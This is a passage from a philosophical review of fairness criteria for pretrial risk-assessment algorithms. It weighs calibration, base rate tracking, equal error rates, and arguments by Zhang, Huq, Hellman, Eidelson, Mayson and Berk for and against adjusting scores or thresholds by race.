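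*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point with an analogy. If someone claims that only blue whales are healthy, a healthy red whale of one type refutes the general claim, but whales of another type might still need to be blue to be healthy.

Viganò and colleagues distinguish predictions based on a person's own history from predictions based on other people's. You can find out a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so a risk tool relies on what happened when courts released similar people. Viganò and colleagues compare this with two car insurers. One sets your premium using only your own driving record, while the other also uses the records of people like you in age or gender.

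Viganò and colleagues argue that the second practice is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Preventing serious crime might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistaken predictions is in proportion across groups, and equal error rates might make it so. They don't claim to know which criterion is right, only that Hedden hasn't ruled these criteria out for tools like COMPAS.

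The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has questioned the distinction, since evidence about one person also depends on generalisations. An insurer can learn something about a driver from three past accidents partly because of what it knows about drivers in general. Viganò and colleagues reply that one could at least conceivably generalise from one person's past alone. That may be true, but no court could predict rearrest this way.

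Hedden's second version also suggests an answer to Viganò and colleagues. Scoring people with a tool trained on other people's records might wrong everyone scored, by failing to treat them as individuals. But if people were assigned to rooms at random, the scoring would not wrong anyone because of their room. Even if Viganò and colleagues are right, their argument supports equal error rates more naturally than equal distributions, and when base rates differ no useful tool can have both.

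Another objection is that Hedden treats fairness as all or nothing. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that miscalibration and unequal errors are better seen as matters of degree, since a large imbalance is generally more troubling than a small one. A criterion could then matter to fairness without being necessary for it. Hedden anticipates this objection and replies that if the coin algorithm is perfectly fair, its violations of the other criteria don't make it even slightly unfair.

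Other critics argue that fairness doesn't require calibration either. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that we don't usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and argues that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. If these critics are right, a developer doesn't wrong anyone merely by making scores less calibrated. The argument from equal risk would still apply, because it concerns how courts treat people.

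### Should gaps in scores match gaps in base rates?

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a criterion in 2022 that opposes equal distributions more directly. He calls it base rate tracking, and it requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates:

average score in B − average score in A = base rate in B − base rate in A

The reasoning behind it can be put like this:

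1. A tool is unfair to a group if it makes the group look riskier, compared with another group, than it really is.
2. If the gap in average scores is larger or smaller than the gap in base rates, the tool does this to one of the two groups.
3. So the two gaps must match.

In the example of two groups with 1,000 people each, the base rates are 26% and 36%, so base rate tracking requires average scores to be 10 percentage points apart. Equalising the distributions, fully or partly, shrinks that gap and so violates the criterion. If base rates are equal, the criterion requires equal averages and permits equal distributions.

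Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration. Base rate tracking requires the gap between groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. Calibrated scores always meet this requirement, since each group's average score equals its base rate. Adding 5 points to everyone's calibrated score would make the scores miscalibrated, but they would still satisfy base rate tracking because the gap between the averages would not change.

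Base rate tracking can also detect exaggeration that a looser form of calibration misses. The looser form requires each score to correspond to the same rearrest rate in every group, but the score doesn't have to equal that rate. Suppose a developer changed every 0.1 to 0.05 and every 0.6 to 0.95 in the example's accurate scores. Each score would still correspond to the same rearrest rate in both groups, but the groups' average scores would be 30.5% and 48.5%, a gap of 18 points.

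*Reevaluating COMPAS* applies Eva's criterion to COMPAS. ProPublica's figures allow a rough version of the test. The share of defendants labelled higher-risk was 24 percentage points higher among Black defendants than white defendants, while the gap in recorded rearrest rates was about 12 points. By this test, the labels exaggerate the difference. The scores themselves may not, because a cut point alone can widen a gap. Still, anyone who opposes equalising scores because they should reflect real differences has a reason to object to labels that make those differences look twice as large.

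Stewart and colleagues also prove that base rate tracking, like calibration, conflicts with equal error rates. When base rates differ, only perfect prediction can satisfy both. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, another condition weaker than calibration, which can be satisfied together with equal error rates.

A weakness of Eva's criterion is that it depends only on averages. The crude tool described earlier, which scores people only by their group, satisfies it, and so does a tool that swaps the scores of the safest and riskiest people within a group. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) connects the criterion to the treatment of individuals by showing that it is closely related to a principle from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues. That principle limits how differently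 an algorithm may treat two people, based on how different they are.

A deeper objection is that the gap in base rates may result from injustice, so a tool that tracks the gap passes the injustice on. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending. They reply that this doesn't make estimates of people's current risk inaccurate, and that calling an algorithm unfair for identifying a real pattern would be misleading. This is a good defence of the estimates, but a court still has to decide whether to act on them.

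### Who bears the cost of a missed risk?

Victims also have an interest in accurate scores:

1. Most violent crime occurs between people of the same racial group.
2. If a court releases more high-risk people from one group, most of the additional victims will therefore belong to that group.
3. Equalising detention rates usually means releasing more high-risk people from the group with the higher scores.
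4. So the group that gains from fewer detentions also bears much of the cost in additional crime.

Corbett-Davies and Goel support the first premise with a 1987 study and cite 2012 figures showing that victims of violence usually know the offender. They also argue that if the harms and benefits of detention stay within each community and are about the same for everyone, the single threshold that is best for society is also best for each community. Separate thresholds would then be too strict for one group and too lenient for the other, leaving both worse off.

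The example of the court with 600 places shows how much depends on crime staying within groups. To equalise detention, the court jails 100 more people from Group A, each with a risk of 0.3, and 100 fewer from Group B, each with a risk of 0.6. It can expect 30 fewer crimes by members of A and 60 more by members of B, if each rearrest stands for one crime. Suppose that a crime does twice as much harm as a detention, and that the harm of a detention falls on the detained person's group:

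| Crimes with a victim from the offender's group | Change for Group A | Change for Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 fewer victims and 100 more detentions: a net loss equal to 40 detentions | 60 more victims and 100 fewer detentions: a net loss equal to 20 detentions |
| 80% | 12 fewer victims and 100 more detentions: a net loss equal to 76 detentions | 42 more victims and 100 fewer detentions: a net gain equal to 16 detentions |

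If all crime stays within groups, both groups lose, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argue. If 80% does, Group B gains overall because Group A bears some of the additional crime. In this example, B loses only if more than about 89% of crimes stay within groups, though that threshold would be lower if the people released from B were more dangerous. Equalising still does more harm than good overall in both rows, but the group with higher scores isn't always better off without it.

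The result also depends on how bad detention is compared with crime. Suppose that all crime stays within groups, but members of Group B think a crime is only one and a half times as bad as a detention. To them, 60 more crimes would be as bad as 90 more detentions, so they would still gain overall if there were also 100 fewer detentions.

The victims' argument can therefore conflict with the argument from equal risk. If Black communities suffer more from detention than white communities do, concern for their interests could favour a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants. Courts would then treat people with the same risk differently, which is incompatible with the argument from equal risk. Someone who relies on both arguments has to say which takes priority.

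### Equality that benefits nobody

A group's disadvantage can also disappear because everyone else's situation gets worse. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the basis of another argument:

1. If a change makes some people in every group worse off and nobody better off, it is not an improvement, however equal the result.
2. Equalising rates between groups can be a change of this kind.
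3. So the fact that a change makes rates more equal isn't enough to justify it.

The 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, written with three others, illustrates this with diabetes screening. In survey data on about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had the disease. According to the research they draw on, a blood test is worthwhile for people with a risk of at least 1.5%. At that threshold, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans would qualify for a test.

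To test 75% of each group, doctors could raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Asian Americans with a risk of 2% would then miss a test they need, and white Americans with a risk of 1.2% would get one that isn't worth the trouble. Nobody would benefit, since there are enough tests for everyone who needs one.

Courts are different, because detention burdens one person mainly to protect others. When a court raises the threshold for detaining members of a group, the people it releases as a result are clearly better off, even if some future victims are worse off. Equalizing detention rates this way benefits someone, so the objection in its strict form doesn't apply.

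Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise the difference between the two situations. They give the example of a college that has too few places for its applicants and wants its students to be both well prepared and diverse. They prove that several complex definitions of fairness almost always lead to a policy that is worse on both counts than some alternative. But they point out that the college can sometimes equalise admission rates without doing worse on both.

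The college chooses a threshold for each of the two groups. It must fill its places and admit both groups at the same rate, and two thresholds are enough to meet both conditions. More demanding definitions of fairness impose more conditions than two thresholds can meet. A court might similarly want to prevent crime and detain fewer Black people. Someone who cares about both goals could see equal detention rates as a reasonable compromise, although Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such policies often conflict with broader goals.

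The objection is stronger when a developer achieves equality by discarding information. In the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel blur the scores of Black defendants in Broward County by merging low-risk and high-risk people into larger and larger groups and giving everyone in a group the average score. With the threshold at 25%, by the time the false positive rate for Black defendants falls to that of white defendants, the AUC for Black defendants has dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. Which Black defendants the court detains then depends largely on chance.

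A supporter of equalising can accept all this and still hold that equality is one value among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints. A complaint that the court treated you worse than someone else is comparative, while a complaint that it jailed you on weak evidence is non-comparative because it doesn't depend on how the court treated anyone else. Levelling down can answer comparative complaints while giving more people grounds for non-comparative ones.

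### What the arguments assume

The argument from equal risk applies to the risk of offending, but tools estimate the risk of arrest. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that police detect 50% of reoffenders in Group A and 69% in Group B. A 30% chance of rearrest then corresponds to a 60% chance of reoffending in A but only about 43% in B. The reason for using a single threshold is to treat people with the same risk alike, but if that means the risk of reoffending, a court that uses a threshold of 30% in A would need one of about 41% in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors of this kind "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". The same problem affects base rate tracking, because if the scores should predict reoffending and both groups reoffend at the same rate, it requires equal average scores even if their arrest rates differ.

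A second assumption is that the court's response to risk is justified. With a threshold of 25%, three out of four people at the threshold would not have committed a violent crime if released. If a 25% risk is too low to justify jailing anyone, the court wrongs everyone it jails at that risk, even if it treats them all alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a court could offer some defendants help instead of detaining them. A high score would then be less of a burden, and a racial difference in scores would matter less or might even benefit the group with higher scores.

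The arguments from equal risk and from coins and rooms are also about fairness to individuals. Hedden considers only whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group, and says it isn't obvious that anyone owes fairness to groups as such. But if courts have jailed too many members of a group for generations, the group may have a claim that the courts should stop adding to the harm. A tool could violate that claim even if it is fair to each member it scores.

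## What is the case for giving up accuracy to bring scores closer?

On the argument from equal risk, a court should treat two defendants alike if they are equally dangerous. Critics reply that danger is only one side of the decision. Jailing one of the two may do much more damage than jailing the other, because of what has already happened to the people around them. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, builds a detailed case on this idea:

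1. Equality matters because people should be able to live together as equals.
2. To do that, everyone needs certain basic capabilities.
3. Detention takes some of these capabilities away from the people in jail and, where many residents are already behind bars, from their neighbours too.
4. Because of past and present injustice, the neighbourhoods with the most people behind bars are disproportionately Black.
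5. Detaining a Black defendant therefore tends to do more damage to equality than detaining a white defendant who poses the same risk.
6. So if courts use a risk tool, the fairest version gives Black defendants somewhat lower scores or a more lenient threshold.

Zhang takes no position on whether courts should use these tools at all, and allows that ending pretrial detention might be fairer still.

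### Living together as equals

The first two steps come from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Her theory, relational equality, defines equality by how people relate to each other. A more familiar view defines it as giving everyone the same amount of something, such as income or, for a risk tool, the same error rate. For Anderson, people are equals when nobody dominates, exploits or marginalises anyone else, and when everyone can participate fully in a democratic society.

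This requires capabilities for three roles. As human beings, people need food, shelter, health care and safety. As participants in an economy, they need an education and a free choice of occupation. As citizens, they need the vote and need other people to take them seriously. Anderson doesn't ask for equality in everything. Everyone in the United States needs a working command of English, for example, but nobody needs to be good at cards.

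Zhang illustrates the difference with an algorithm that Los Angeles County used to decide which homeless people to house. A lottery would give everyone an equal chance, but the losers would remain homeless, so the county would still fall short of relational equality. By the same reasoning, a court doesn't achieve relational equality simply by jailing equal shares of two groups. Green (2021) similarly argues in *Impossibility of What?* that formal measures of fairness are a poor guide to social equality.

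### What detention does

Zhang describes losses in all three roles. Jails expose people to assault, disease and a higher risk of suicide. Detainees can lose their jobs and homes, and they plead guilty more often than people who await trial at home. Detainees keep the right to vote but often can't get a ballot or registration form. Detention also carries a stigma, even without a conviction.

*The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) provides some of the best evidence on these effects. Like the study by Arnold and colleagues, it uses the near-random assignment of cases to stricter or more lenient judges. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. The paper also reports "suggestive evidence" that detention reduced formal employment.

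Detention's effect on convictions can raise a person's later scores, because convictions add points on the PSA. If a man with a clean record is detained and pleads guilty to get out of jail, he will have a higher total at his next arrest than an identical man whom a lenient judge released and who avoided conviction. Laufer (2020), in *Compounding Injustice*, examines this kind of feedback, in which disadvantage builds up among people the state considers high risk.

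The evidence on whether detention increases later offending is mixed. Zhang cites a 2013 study in which low- and moderate-risk defendants detained for even a few days had more new criminal activity afterwards. A 2018 study she cites found more rearrests over two years among people held for at least three days, after controlling for initial risk. But judges may have detained people for reasons missing from the data. Dobbie and colleagues, whose method largely avoids this problem, found no detectable effect on future crime, but they did find that detention reduced missed court dates and crime before trial.

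Detention may mostly postpone crime, preventing some before trial and causing about as much later. This is a weaker claim than Zhang's, that detention makes people more likely to offend overall, but it still weakens the case for detention as a way to protect victims, at least for defendants judges disagree about. A small change in the threshold would probably affect many of the same people. But the weaker case for detention is a reason to detain fewer people of every race.

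### Does each detention do more harm in some neighbourhoods?

The racial part of Zhang's conclusion depends on the harm to communities. She cites research finding that people in neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates were more likely to have mental health disorders, whether or not they had been in jail. Other research describes how churches and neighbourhood associations weaken as adults move back and forth between the neighbourhood and prison. These networks help people find work, so their loss affects residents who have never had trouble with the law.

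Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, uses studies from roughly 2009 to 2014 to show the scale of incarceration. On any given day, one in eight Black men in their twenties was in prison or jail. Among men who dropped out of high school, 69% of Black men and 15% of white men would go to prison at some point. One in four Black children had a parent who went to prison or jail.

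These figures show that Black communities bear more of the total harm, but step 5 of Zhang's argument also requires each additional detention to do more harm where many people are already absent. If every detention did the same harm, a neighbourhood with ten times as many detentions would suffer ten times as much, but releasing one person would do the same good there as anywhere else. The harm per detention could rise if, say, families can lean on relatives when one adult is away but not when three are.

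The most direct evidence of such a difference is a finding, cited by Huq, that parental incarceration was associated with a 49% increase in infant mortality among Black families, with no similar increase among white families. This association doesn't establish causation, and it concerns incarceration in general, which often lasts much longer than pretrial detention. The premise is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the difference well enough to set a threshold.

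### Concentrating and compounding injustice

Zhang distinguishes two ways an equally accurate tool can produce unequal justice. One is by concentrating injustice, which happens when the tool's harmful errors fall more heavily on one group. Zhang's example is COMPAS, which had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Such a disparity would be a problem even in a society with no history of racial injustice.

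A tool compounds injustice when it makes an existing injustice worse. Suppose the false positive rate is 20% in both groups. If one group's neighbourhoods have already lost many adults to prison because of past discrimination, false positives do more damage there. Equal error rates would keep false positives from being concentrated in one group, but they wouldn't offset this extra damage. To do that, a court would need a lower false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones.

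The idea of compounding injustice comes from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she argues that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if they had no part in the original wrong. In her main example, a life insurer charges a victim of domestic abuse more because she is more likely to die. The price is accurate, but the insurer is using the abuse, or its effects, as a reason to make the victim worse off.

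More accurate data wouldn't solve this problem. Hellman, like Mayson, separates distorted records from real differences caused by injustice. Even with perfect data, a risk tool could penalise people for those differences. For example, the Missouri youth tool that Russell describes counts whether a parent has been in prison. If an unjust sentence put the parent there, a higher score passes some of that injustice on to the child.

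Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that this is a distinct wrong. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state cares only about violence, and would find the test just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man the same as anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible for his situation and as dangerous. Much of what goes into a risk score is similar to this test, since criminal history would probably predict rearrest in a just society too. Hellman has replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

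Even if Hellman is right, her principle supports only modest changes. She says that other reasons can outweigh it and that it may matter only "at the margins", for people who fall just short of the cutoff. Its effect also depends on what has happened to each person, so it would favour a white defendant whose risk comes from childhood abuse and do little for a Black defendant whose risk has nothing to do with injustice.

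Eidelson's own argument is about future effects. When race is correlated with worse jobs, poorer health and fewer opportunities, people start to use race to guess what someone is like. The people judged this way come to expect it and may put less effort into skills that employers will overlook, which keeps the pattern going. With segregation, one person's setback also harms friends and neighbours. Decisions that weaken the pattern therefore do good, however it arose.

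This argument fails if a change doesn't reduce inequality. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules to help Black applicants, many of whom then default and lose their homes. A court would make the same mistake if a lenient threshold led to so much violence in Black neighbourhoods that residents ended up worse off.

### Huq's test

Huq proposes testing whether a tool harms a minority group more than it helps that group. If it does, it raises a concern about racial equity because it deepens racial stratification, the ranking of racial groups in wealth, opportunity and status. He counts the harm from every detention, even when the person would have offended, because a child still loses a parent.

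Someone might object that detention harms white defendants more because they have higher earnings to lose on average. Huq replies that it would be wrong to use Black people's lower incomes to discount their losses, and that poorer families have less to fall back on.

Since most crime takes place within racial groups, Huq assumes that each group receives most of the safety and harm from detaining its members. The right threshold for a group is then the risk at which the expected safety benefit of a detention equals its harm. This was 0.5 in the earlier example of two groups with 1,000 people each, because preventing a crime did twice as much good as a detention did harm. If the effects on families and neighbours make a detention in Group B 30% more harmful, B's threshold rises to 0.65.

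The resulting detention rates may be far from equal. With B's threshold at 0.65, the court detains nobody from Group B, whose riskiest members are at 0.6, but still detains 200 people from Group A. If the additional harm is only 10%, B's threshold is 0.55 and the court still detains 400 people from B. Real risks are spread more smoothly, so the change would be less abrupt, but the two detention rates would match only by coincidence.

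Huq thinks a single threshold is fair for serious crimes, because detention's effects on families and neighbours are "rounding errors" compared with a murder or an armed robbery. For lesser crimes he favours a higher threshold for Black suspects. But a court weighs a detention against only the chance of a murder. Suppose preventing a violent crime does 20 times as much good as a detention does harm, so the threshold is a 5% risk of such a crime. If the effects on others make detention 50% more harmful, the threshold rises to 7.5%. For a crime only twice as bad as a detention, it rises from 50% to 75%. Both thresholds rise by half, so the effects on others matter for serious crimes too.

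The test can also favour harsher treatment. Huq notes that some Black politicians and police chiefs once supported intensive policing of Black neighbourhoods because they believed it would protect residents. He thinks they were mistaken, but accepts that if they had been right, a lower threshold for Black people would have been justified. Huq considers equal high-risk shares to be evidence at best. Comparing the shares shows whether one group bears more of the burden than another, but not whether either group gains or loses overall.

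### Trust in the courts

Another argument concerns legitimacy, the public's belief that an institution deserves its authority. Police and courts rely on people to report crimes, give evidence and come to hearings. If a racially skewed system makes people less willing to do these things, narrowing the gap in scores between racial groups could improve safety even though it makes the scores less accurate.

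Huq cites interviews with young Black men who came to see the police as unjust after stops they considered unfair. He also cites a New York study that found that seeing police use force in stops with little justification can lead people to disengage from government. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that distrust of the police may be one reason for low arrest rates in areas with more Black offenders. If so, more trust could help police solve violent crimes against Black victims.

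But this evidence is about encounters on the street, and people may not react to a score in the same way. A defendant may accept an unwelcome decision if the judge explains it well. Treating equally risky people differently by race could also reduce trust among victims or white defendants.

The public sees who goes to jail rather than who gets which score, so the argument also supports narrowing racial gaps in jailing. Even equal jailing rates might not look equal. If the same proportion of each racial group in Broward County were scored higher-risk, Black defendants would receive 51% of the higher-risk scores, down from 66%, because they make up 51% of all defendants. If police had arrested Black people too readily, a jail that was 51% Black would still reflect that.

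### The cost to victims

The victims' argument counts against all of these arguments, but Zhang replies that criminal justice already gives up some safety for other values. Police could catch more criminals if they could search homes without a warrant, and prosecutors could convict more if they could force spouses to testify or try people twice for the same crime. If society accepts more crime to protect privacy and marriage, it can also accept some for equality.

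This reply shows that safety doesn't always come first, but not how much safety to give up for equality. The protections Zhang mentions also apply to everyone, whereas her proposal would treat defendants differently by race. She leaves the exact trade-off to local democratic decisions, as long as additional crime doesn't make residents substantially less safe, because that would take away a capability that relational equality requires.

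Zhang thinks courts are unlikely to reach that limit because most new offences before trial are minor. In Washington, D.C., she notes, only 1% of defendants released before trial went on to commit a violent offence. But that figure covers everyone released, most of whom were probably well below the detention threshold. A more lenient threshold would release riskier people. In the Broward study, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants for a violent offence within two years, though that period is longer than the few weeks or months before a trial.

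A better answer may be that detention is not the only way to prevent crime. Huq cites an estimate that cutting imprisonment from its 2009 level to its 1984 level, and spending the savings on police, would prevent about 130,000 violent crimes a year. Another study he cites found that 10 additional community organisations per 100,000 residents lowered the murder rate by 9%. Adjusting a risk score would not bring about either change. If a court released more people without such spending, some victims would still be exposed to crimes that detention would have prevented, at least before trial.

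### Treating equally risky people differently

A white defendant might complain that he is in jail while a Black defendant with the same risk is at home. Zhang accepts that her proposal treats similar people differently, but she thinks it can still be just because detaining them affects other people differently.

This answers part of the complaint. Judges can reasonably consider other people's interests, for example when a defendant has children. But according to Zhang, much of the additional harm falls on neighbours, so the white defendant stays in jail because his neighbourhood would cope with his absence better than a Black defendant's would. That is a strange reason to give someone for detaining him. His complaint is weaker if the court would have detained him anyway and has only become more lenient towards others, and stronger if the jail has a fixed number of places and he now fills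 one that a Black defendant would have had.

He could also ask why the court looks at race when the argument is about neighbourhoods. Suppose a court sees 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and 600 of the Black defendants and 100 of the white defendants come from neighbourhoods with many residents in prison. A more lenient threshold for Black defendants would cover 400 people from other neighbourhoods and miss the 100 white defendants from these ones. A more lenient threshold for people from these neighbourhoods would cover exactly the 700 defendants whose detention does the additional harm.

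Zhang and Huq both allow for this. Zhang says the details should depend on each city's incarceration rates and that her argument may apply to other communities. Huq suggests that some places could use social and economic disadvantage instead of race. But one part of Zhang's argument can't be restated this way. She says that jailing more Black people strengthens the public's association of Blackness with crime, which harms Black people wherever they live.

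Lower scores for Black defendants could also reinforce that association. Some people would take an official adjustment as an admission that Black defendants are more dangerous, and judges might trust a Black defendant's low score less than a white defendant's. Eidelson quotes the legal scholar Randall Kennedy's similar warning that affirmative action can reinforce racist stereotypes by placing people where they are conspicuously less prepared than their peers. One violent crime by someone released under the lenient rule could have the same effect. But keeping the existing scores also creates stigma, because more Black people go to jail. Neither Zhang nor Eidelson offers evidence that would settle which stigma is worse.

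### Does any argument support exactly equal distributions?

None of the main arguments for giving up accuracy requires equal score distributions. Zhang would lower Black defendants' scores "slightly" and leave white defendants' scores alone, whereas equalising the distributions with the least loss of accuracy also means raising some scores in the lower-scoring group. She would stop when the remaining false positives no longer did much damage or the additional crime became too harmful, and the distributions needn't match at either point. Even if a tool predicted perfectly, she would release some Black defendants who were going to commit minor crimes. *Reprogramming Fairness*, which models a sentencing tool on affirmative action in university admissions, aims for equal error rates instead.

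Eidelson's argument comes closer, because every reduction in a racial gap may help to weaken the pattern. But each further step costs more accuracy, and going halfway costs only a quarter as much as going all the way. Suppose each percentage point by which the average scores move together is worth the same. If closing the whole gap is worth exactly what it costs, the best choice is to go halfway. Going all the way is best only if closing the gap is worth at least twice its cost. (This treats squared error as the cost.)

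The case for compensation could support giving racial groups exactly the same distribution of scores. If two groups would have had the same distribution of risk without past injustice, a court might compensate by giving each group the scores it would have had then. But nobody knows what those scores would be, and they could still differ between groups for innocent reasons such as age. Leniency is also an odd form of compensation, since it goes only to people whom police arrest and harms some crime victims from the same group. Eidelson cites Anderson's point about affirmative action, that cash payments to every member of a disadvantaged group would be a better form of rough compensation.

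### When the case is strongest

The case for closer scores is strongest when a high score has severe consequences. Most of the harms Zhang and Huq describe come from locking people up. If a high score leads only to a text message before each hearing, there is much less reason to give up accuracy. If it leads to help, lowering the score could hurt the person the help is meant to protect. Mayson would rather have courts respond to risk with support than equalise the scores, because equalising means ranking people against others of their own race instead of estimating each person's risk.

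The case for closer scores is also stronger when little accuracy would be lost. Hellman's principle may matter only for close calls, but some adjustments are close calls. In the court with 400 places, equal detention led to no additional rearrests, and in Broward County leaving out neighbourhood data narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. In such cases even a weak reason for closer scores may be enough. The reason has to be much stronger when equalising would mean releasing people with twice the risk of those detained in their place, as in the court with 600 places.

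Finally, the case is stronger when the institution that uses the scores helped to cause the gap. Hellman argues that even an employer with no part in a wrong has some reason not to make it worse, but is less responsible for the harm than the state that provided the unequal schools. A court system that caused the harm has a duty to repair it as well as not to add to it. In the research that Russell cites, for example, contact with the juvenile justice system was associated with more arrests in adulthood. If that system drew in more Black teenagers than white teenagers for the same conduct, it caused part of the later gap in arrests. It then has good reason to give those early contacts less weight in a score, even if they help to predict future arrests.

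## Which scores should move, and should the score change or the decision?

A developer who wants two groups to have the same score distribution can lower one group's scores, raise the other's, or move both to a point in between. All three options remove the gap, but each results in different people being jailed. A court can also keep accurate scores and change how it uses them, for example by using a different threshold for detention or offering help instead.

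### The baseline problem

The same choice came up in sentencing decades ago. *Empirically Based Sentencing Guidelines and Ethical Considerations* (Fisher and Kadane, 1983) examines guidelines based on past sentences. An analyst works out the average sentence for each kind of offence and criminal record, and judges must explain any sentence far from that average. This approach assumes that past sentences were right on average, which can't be true if judges gave Black defendants longer sentences for the same offence and record.

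Leaving race out of the analysis would let prior record act as a proxy for it, so Fisher and Kadane include race and then use the same value for it in every future case. They call the choice of that value an "inescapable ethical decision". Suppose that, for the same burglary and the same record, judges gave Black defendants 24 months on average and white defendants 18. The new guideline could be 18, 21 or 24 months for everyone. All three are racially neutral, but they differ by up to six months in prison.

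A court might try to avoid the decision by keeping its old average sentence. If 70% of past defendants were Black, that average would be 22.2 months. Fisher and Kadane object that this treats the old average as right even though it depends on the racial mix of past cases. The court could also go outside the range and give everyone 15 months, which is more lenient than judges used to be with white defendants. But it would then no longer be using past sentences as a guide. Fisher and Kadane would rather derive guidelines from ethical principles, as they say Minnesota did.

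Risk scores raise the same problem. Take the two groups of 1,000 people again, and suppose the court detains everyone with a score of at least 0.5:

| Scores | Detained from A | Detained from B | Expected rearrests among people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 200 | 400 | 260 |
| B's scores lowered to match A's | 200 | 200 | 380 |
| A's scores raised to match B's | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Both moved to the midpoint | 200 | 200 | 380 |
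| Both moved to the midpoint, with a threshold of 0.4 | 400 | 400 | 200 |

Lowering B's scores releases 200 people with a risk of 0.6, while raising A's jails 200 people with a risk of 0.3. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, lowering B's scores does net harm equal to 40 detentions, and raising A's does net harm equal to 80.

The midpoint minimises the loss of accuracy, but it isn't a compromise in who goes to jail. It gives 200 people in each group a score of 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5 they all go home, and with a threshold of 0.4 they all go to jail. (The first three rows of the table are the same with either threshold.)

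The baseline matters less if the jail has a fixed number of places. With 600 places, a court that fills them from the highest score down and breaks ties at random will detain about 300 people from each group under any of the three adjustments.

Raising scores may also do more harm than the table shows. Russell cites a study of 40,000 young people in Florida in which low-risk youths whom courts placed in residential facilities were rearrested more often than similar youths who stayed at home. If the placements caused the difference, raising low scores to equalize groups could lead to some of the crime that the higher scores predict.

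### Why Berk and colleagues use white arrestees as the standard

Berk and colleagues say that recent overviews of fairness commonly neglect the problem Fisher and Kadane raised. They address it by treating Black arrestees as if they were white, so they moved only Black arrestees' records.

One of their reasons is that white arrestees' records probably contain few arrests that result from overpolicing, so a tool trained on those records has a cleaner standard. Another reason is political, since white arrestees have less to object to if their own forecasts stay the same. They also warn that a developer who ignores the baseline can make every group equally worse off.

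The data argument is weaker for violent arrests, which Berk and colleagues predict, than for drug arrests. Fogliato and colleagues found that police in 16 states were more likely to make an arrest for a violent offence when the offender was white. So even if white people's records are free of overpolicing, they may not show what even-handed policing would have recorded for everyone.

A standard based on white arrestees is also only as good as courts' treatment of them. Berk and colleagues accept that the tool may have significant defects, as long as it is the customary procedure for white people. But most of their classifier's forecasts of violence for white arrestees were wrong. If it is wrong to jail white people on such weak forecasts, it is still wrong when courts jail Black people at the same rate. A court could instead be more lenient with everyone, like the court that chose 15 months.

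Berk and colleagues also go further than Fisher and Kadane's main proposal, which removes only the direct effect of race on sentences. Under that proposal, a Black defendant with a long record would still get a longer sentence than a white defendant with a short one, whereas transport changes the record itself. In a footnote, Fisher and Kadane describe a similar correction, which would give Black defendants the prior records they would have on average if they were white, and call it a "rather extreme form of affirmative action".

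As an alternative to training a tool on white people, Berk and colleagues consider training it on people of any race from affluent neighbourhoods, where race might matter less. But they see a practical problem. If gang membership predicts violence only in poor neighbourhoods, a tool trained in affluent ones would miss that link.

### Changing the score or the threshold

Suppose a man in Group B has a 0.6 risk of rearrest. A developer could lower his score to 0.45, or the court could keep the score at 0.6 and raise the threshold for Group B to 0.65. Either change would release him, but if the developer lowers the score, the judge sees a 45% chance of rearrest and may set lighter conditions than the real risk calls for. If the court raises the threshold instead, the judge sees the real risk and also that a man from Group A with the same score would be in jail.

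An altered score can hide a large difference in treatment. Mayson describes a study in which Richard Berk adjusted an algorithm so that it rated equal shares of Black and white youths high-risk. The adjusted algorithm made about five false alarms for every missed rearrest among white youths, but nearly two missed rearrests for every false alarm among Black youths. It erred toward flagging white youths and toward not flagging Black youths, but the label "high risk" looked the same for both groups.

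Changing a score can also affect decisions that nobody meant to change. If a probation office uses the same score to decide who gets drug treatment, a score lowered to keep someone out of jail may keep him out of treatment too. A court can instead set a separate threshold for each decision without changing the score.

Mayson argues that a tool with altered scores no longer assesses risk. She calls the result "race-specific risk sorting" and warns that passing it off as risk assessment could cause deep resentment. If people think crime prediction does too much harm to Black communities, she would rather they openly argue for abandoning it.

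This is a good argument for reporting risk honestly, but it doesn't settle how a court should use the scores. Mayson herself separates estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. A court could publish accurate scores and openly apply a more lenient threshold to Black defendants, as Zhang's argument might support. People could still object that the court was treating equally risky defendants differently, but everyone could see the thresholds in dispute.

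Honest scores can still include a correction for unequal detection, provided the court has good evidence for it and publishes it.

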